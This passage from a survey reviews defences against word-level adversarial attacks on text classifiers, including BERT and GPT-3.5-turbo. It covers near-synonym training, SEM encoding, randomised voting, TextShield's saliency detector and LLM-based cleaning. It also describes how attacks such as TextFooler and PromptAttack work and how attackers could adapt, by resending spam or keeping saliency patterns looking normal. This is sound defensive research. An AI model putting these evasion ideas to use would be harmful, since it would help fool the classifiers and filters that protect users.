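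For text, the size of the problem depends on how well d reflects meaning. Counting changed words would work badly, because it makes "tedious" and "gripping" equally far from "dull". Word vectors that keep antonyms apart are much better, but a similarity threshold of 0.5 still admits doubtful replacements. For example, "dull" might be replaced with "deadpan", which may well be praise in a comedy review, but the training procedure would still label the edited review negative. The model would then learn to treat "deadpan" as criticism or, in the worst case, to ignore a real difference in meaning.

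How often this happens is uncertain. In *TextShield*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) checked a sample of 200 attacked texts themselves and judged that 93.0% of TextFooler's edits and 95.0% of PWWS's left the true label unchanged. They judged only the label, so their result is consistent with the earlier finding that most attacks alter meaning. But the readers in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues chose the original label for PWWS's texts less often than Shen and colleagues did. The estimate based on those readers' answers implies that adversarial training on BAE's successful attacks would give over 40% of the new examples the wrong label.

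The procedure of Hauser and colleagues may mislabel more texts than TextFooler does, because it can replace up to 40% of the words, favours less similar replacements and doesn't check the whole sentence. They concede that it is debatable whether such texts are still valid inputs, but argue that training needs the same freedom as the attacks. Their results can't show whether the model has become less sensitive to meaning. A model that treated every word in the neighbourhood of "dull" as negative would resist TextFooler very well, and would probably lose little accuracy on ordinary reviews, where "deadpan" is rare. A contrast set would reveal the damage, because it consists of small edits that should change the prediction.

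The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) of Wang and colleagues enforces invariance instead of teaching it. Before training, it gives near-synonyms a common code:

1. Go through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the rarest. A word's neighbours are at most ten words within a distance of 0.5.
2. If the word has no code yet, give it the code of its closest neighbour that has one. If there is none, the word becomes its own code.
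3. Pass the code on to all neighbours that still lack one.

The classifier receives only the codes, so swapping words within a cluster can't affect its prediction, but training can't recover the distinctions between those words. The clusters can also extend further than intended. If "subdued" is a neighbour of both "quiet" and "dull", all three may get the same code even though "quiet" and "dull" are not neighbours. The classifier would then receive the same input for "A quiet film" and "A dull film". Wang and colleagues chose the limits on neighbours to balance robustness against accuracy.

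Sensitivity training can go wrong in the opposite way, by giving an edit a new label when the true label has not changed. For example, MiCE flipped the prediction for a very positive review by lowering its rating. That edit exposed the classifier's reliance on ratings, but training on it with a negative label would strengthen that reliance. So a changed prediction is not enough to justify a new label. *Macro* keeps an edit for training only if the language model itself predicts the intended class, which removes many failed edits but not those the model wrongly assigns to that class.

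A developer can avoid both mistakes by having people, or at least an independent model, label a sample of the edits, and then discarding the types that often turn out wrong. Measuring both robustness to attacks and accuracy on contrast sets would show whether training has improved one at the expense of the other.

### Randomising the input

Some defences change the text when it reaches the classifier instead of, or in addition to, changing the training data. Attacks often depend on a few carefully chosen words, so replacing words at random can undo them. Hauser and colleagues make eight copies of each incoming text and replace 40% of the words in each copy, leaving stop words alone. They choose the positions and the near-synonyms at random. The classifier processes every copy, and the final prediction is the class with the highest total score:

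ŷ = argmax over j of Σ_i l_j(x_i)

where l_j(x_i) is the classifier's score for class j on copy i before it turns the scores into probabilities.

| | AG News accuracy | TextFooler success | Yelp accuracy | TextFooler success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-synonym training | 94.8% | 52.4% | 97.1% | 29.8% |
| Near-synonym training and voting | 93.8% | 3.9% | 96.6% | 4.4% |
| Voting alone | 87.9% | 10.3% | 94.5% | 6.1% |

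Voting works best on a model already trained on such replacements. Without that training, many random edits mislead the classifier, and accuracy on ordinary news articles falls by almost seven points.

Hauser and colleagues obtained the low success rates by attacking the retrained classifier without voting, then checking how many of the successful texts the vote classified correctly. On AG News, the vote corrected 92% of them, which reduced the success rate from 52.4% to 3.9%. A real attacker would query the whole system and keep only texts that also fool the vote. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that such an attack would still be difficult, because random answers make it harder to rank the words, but they did not test it.

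Randomness also gives an attacker repeated chances. If a spam message has a 4% chance of passing the filter each time, sending it 20 times gives it a 56% chance of getting through at least once. This is a problem for spam filtering, which Hauser and colleagues suggest as an application, because spammers can resend a message with little effort.

Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, did run attacks on the randomised system itself. In every round of training, their method replaces a new random selection of words in each text, so the model trains on many versions of it without the training set growing. The method does the same when making predictions. On IMDB, PWWS reduced a normally trained convolutional network's accuracy to 13.5%, but the randomised network still reached 81.2%. Both were almost 88% accurate without an attack.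 Ordinary adversarial training on PWWS examples didn't help here, leaving accuracy under attack at 10.5%.

This is stronger evidence than a test on texts made for an undefended model, but the attacks were standard ones designed for classifiers that always give the same answer to the same text. PWWS ranks words by small changes in probability, and random substitutions can hide those changes. An attacker could send each version several times and average the results, but this would take more queries. Wang and Wang also choose words without using saliency, which suggests a defence can work well without it. Their networks are too different from BERT for a direct comparison with Hauser and colleagues.

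### Detecting attacks with saliency scores

TextShield, the defence by Shen and colleagues, tries to recognise attacked texts and repair only those:

1. The classifier predicts a label for the incoming text.
2. Four gradient-based methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients, compute saliency scores for that prediction.
3. A small recurrent network for each method reads the sequence of scores and judges whether the text is adversarial. A further layer combines the four judgements.
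4. If the text seems unaltered, the original prediction stands. Otherwise a corrector replaces suspicious words with their most frequent synonyms, and the classifier predicts again.

The corrector suspects a word if its saliency R_i satisfies

R_i > R_min + β (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest scores in the text and β is 0.4 in the best configuration. Frequent synonyms are a sensible choice, because many attacks succeed by inserting words the classifier has rarely seen.

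Shen and colleagues justify the detector by noting that attacks tend to change salient words. But those words were salient in the original text, and the defender has only the edited version. In "A tedious film with superb costumes", the toy model predicts positive because of "superb". With gradient times input as the score, the corrector would flag "superb" and miss "tedious". Plain gradients, which TextShield's corrector uses, are the same for all six words, so they would single out none.

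In practice the scores evidently carry more information than this example suggests. On AG News, choosing the words to correct by rarity instead of saliency lowered accuracy on attacked texts by 7 to 11 points. The detector also recognised word-level attacks well, with F1 scores (which combine missed attacks and false alarms) between 89.9% and 97.5%. Shen and colleagues tested it on each attack after training it without that attack, though some of the attacks left in the training data were closely related.

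| BERT with | IMDB, no attack | IMDB, TextFooler | AG News, no attack | AG News, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.3% | 28.0% | 94.6% | 45.5% |
| SEM | 89.5% | 85.5% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| TextShield | 88.3% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 89.5% |

TextShield recovers most of the lost accuracy, but SEM does almost as well without a detector. TextShield also lowers accuracy on ordinary IMDB reviews by four points. A prediction takes 80 to 90 milliseconds instead of 20 to 30, which is acceptable for many uses.

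The defense works less well against other attacks. Against BERT-Attack, accuracy on AG News reached only 63.0%, even though the detector had trained on examples from that attack. When attacks rewrote whole sentences, the detector's F1 scores fell to between 76.9% and 81.4%. Shen and colleagues report no attack that targets the classifier, detector and corrector together. An attacker who knows about the detector could look for edits that fool the classifier but keep the saliency pattern looking normal.

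### Cleaning the text with a language model

*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) replaces numerical saliency scores with a language model's analysis. It prompts DeepSeek-Reasoner to check each text for suspicious characters, words, sentence structures and shifts in meaning. The model then assesses whether the text was tampered with, explains its changes and writes a cleaned version for the target model to classify.

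The target was GPT-3.5-turbo and the attack was PromptAttack. The cleaning reduced the attack's success rate from 56.0% to 40.9% on single sentences from film reviews, and from 38.7% to 30.1% on full IMDB reviews. It worked best on a task that involves judging whether one text follows from another, where the success rate fell from 34.3% to 13.2%. These gains are modest, and Guan and colleagues admit that the defence is too slow for real-time use on many texts. The test was also fairly easy by 2025 standards, because PromptAttack had almost no success against the newer models that Sultana and colleagues tested.

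The attack again produced its texts before the cleaning began, so the attacker had no chance to adapt. Guan and colleagues also report no accuracy on unattacked texts, although a defence that rewrites its input can easily damage them. In one of their successful examples, an IMDB review calls a film sad and touching, complains about the ending and concludes, "But, except for that, I hate the movie." DeepSeek-Reasoner replaced "hate" with "love", with the explanation that "hate" contradicted the rest of the review. An attacker had probably made the opposite change. But some reviewers praise parts of a film they dislike, and the same reasoning would reverse their verdict before the classifier received it.

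The explanations could help a person catch such mistakes. Two annotators rated 40 of them 4.1 out of 5 for clarity on average, compared with 3.0 for explanations written without step-by-step reasoning. For 72.5% of the examples, at least one annotator would have trusted the defence on similar texts. However, all 40 came from successful defences, so the study did not test whether readers would notice a wrong correction when its explanation is convincing.
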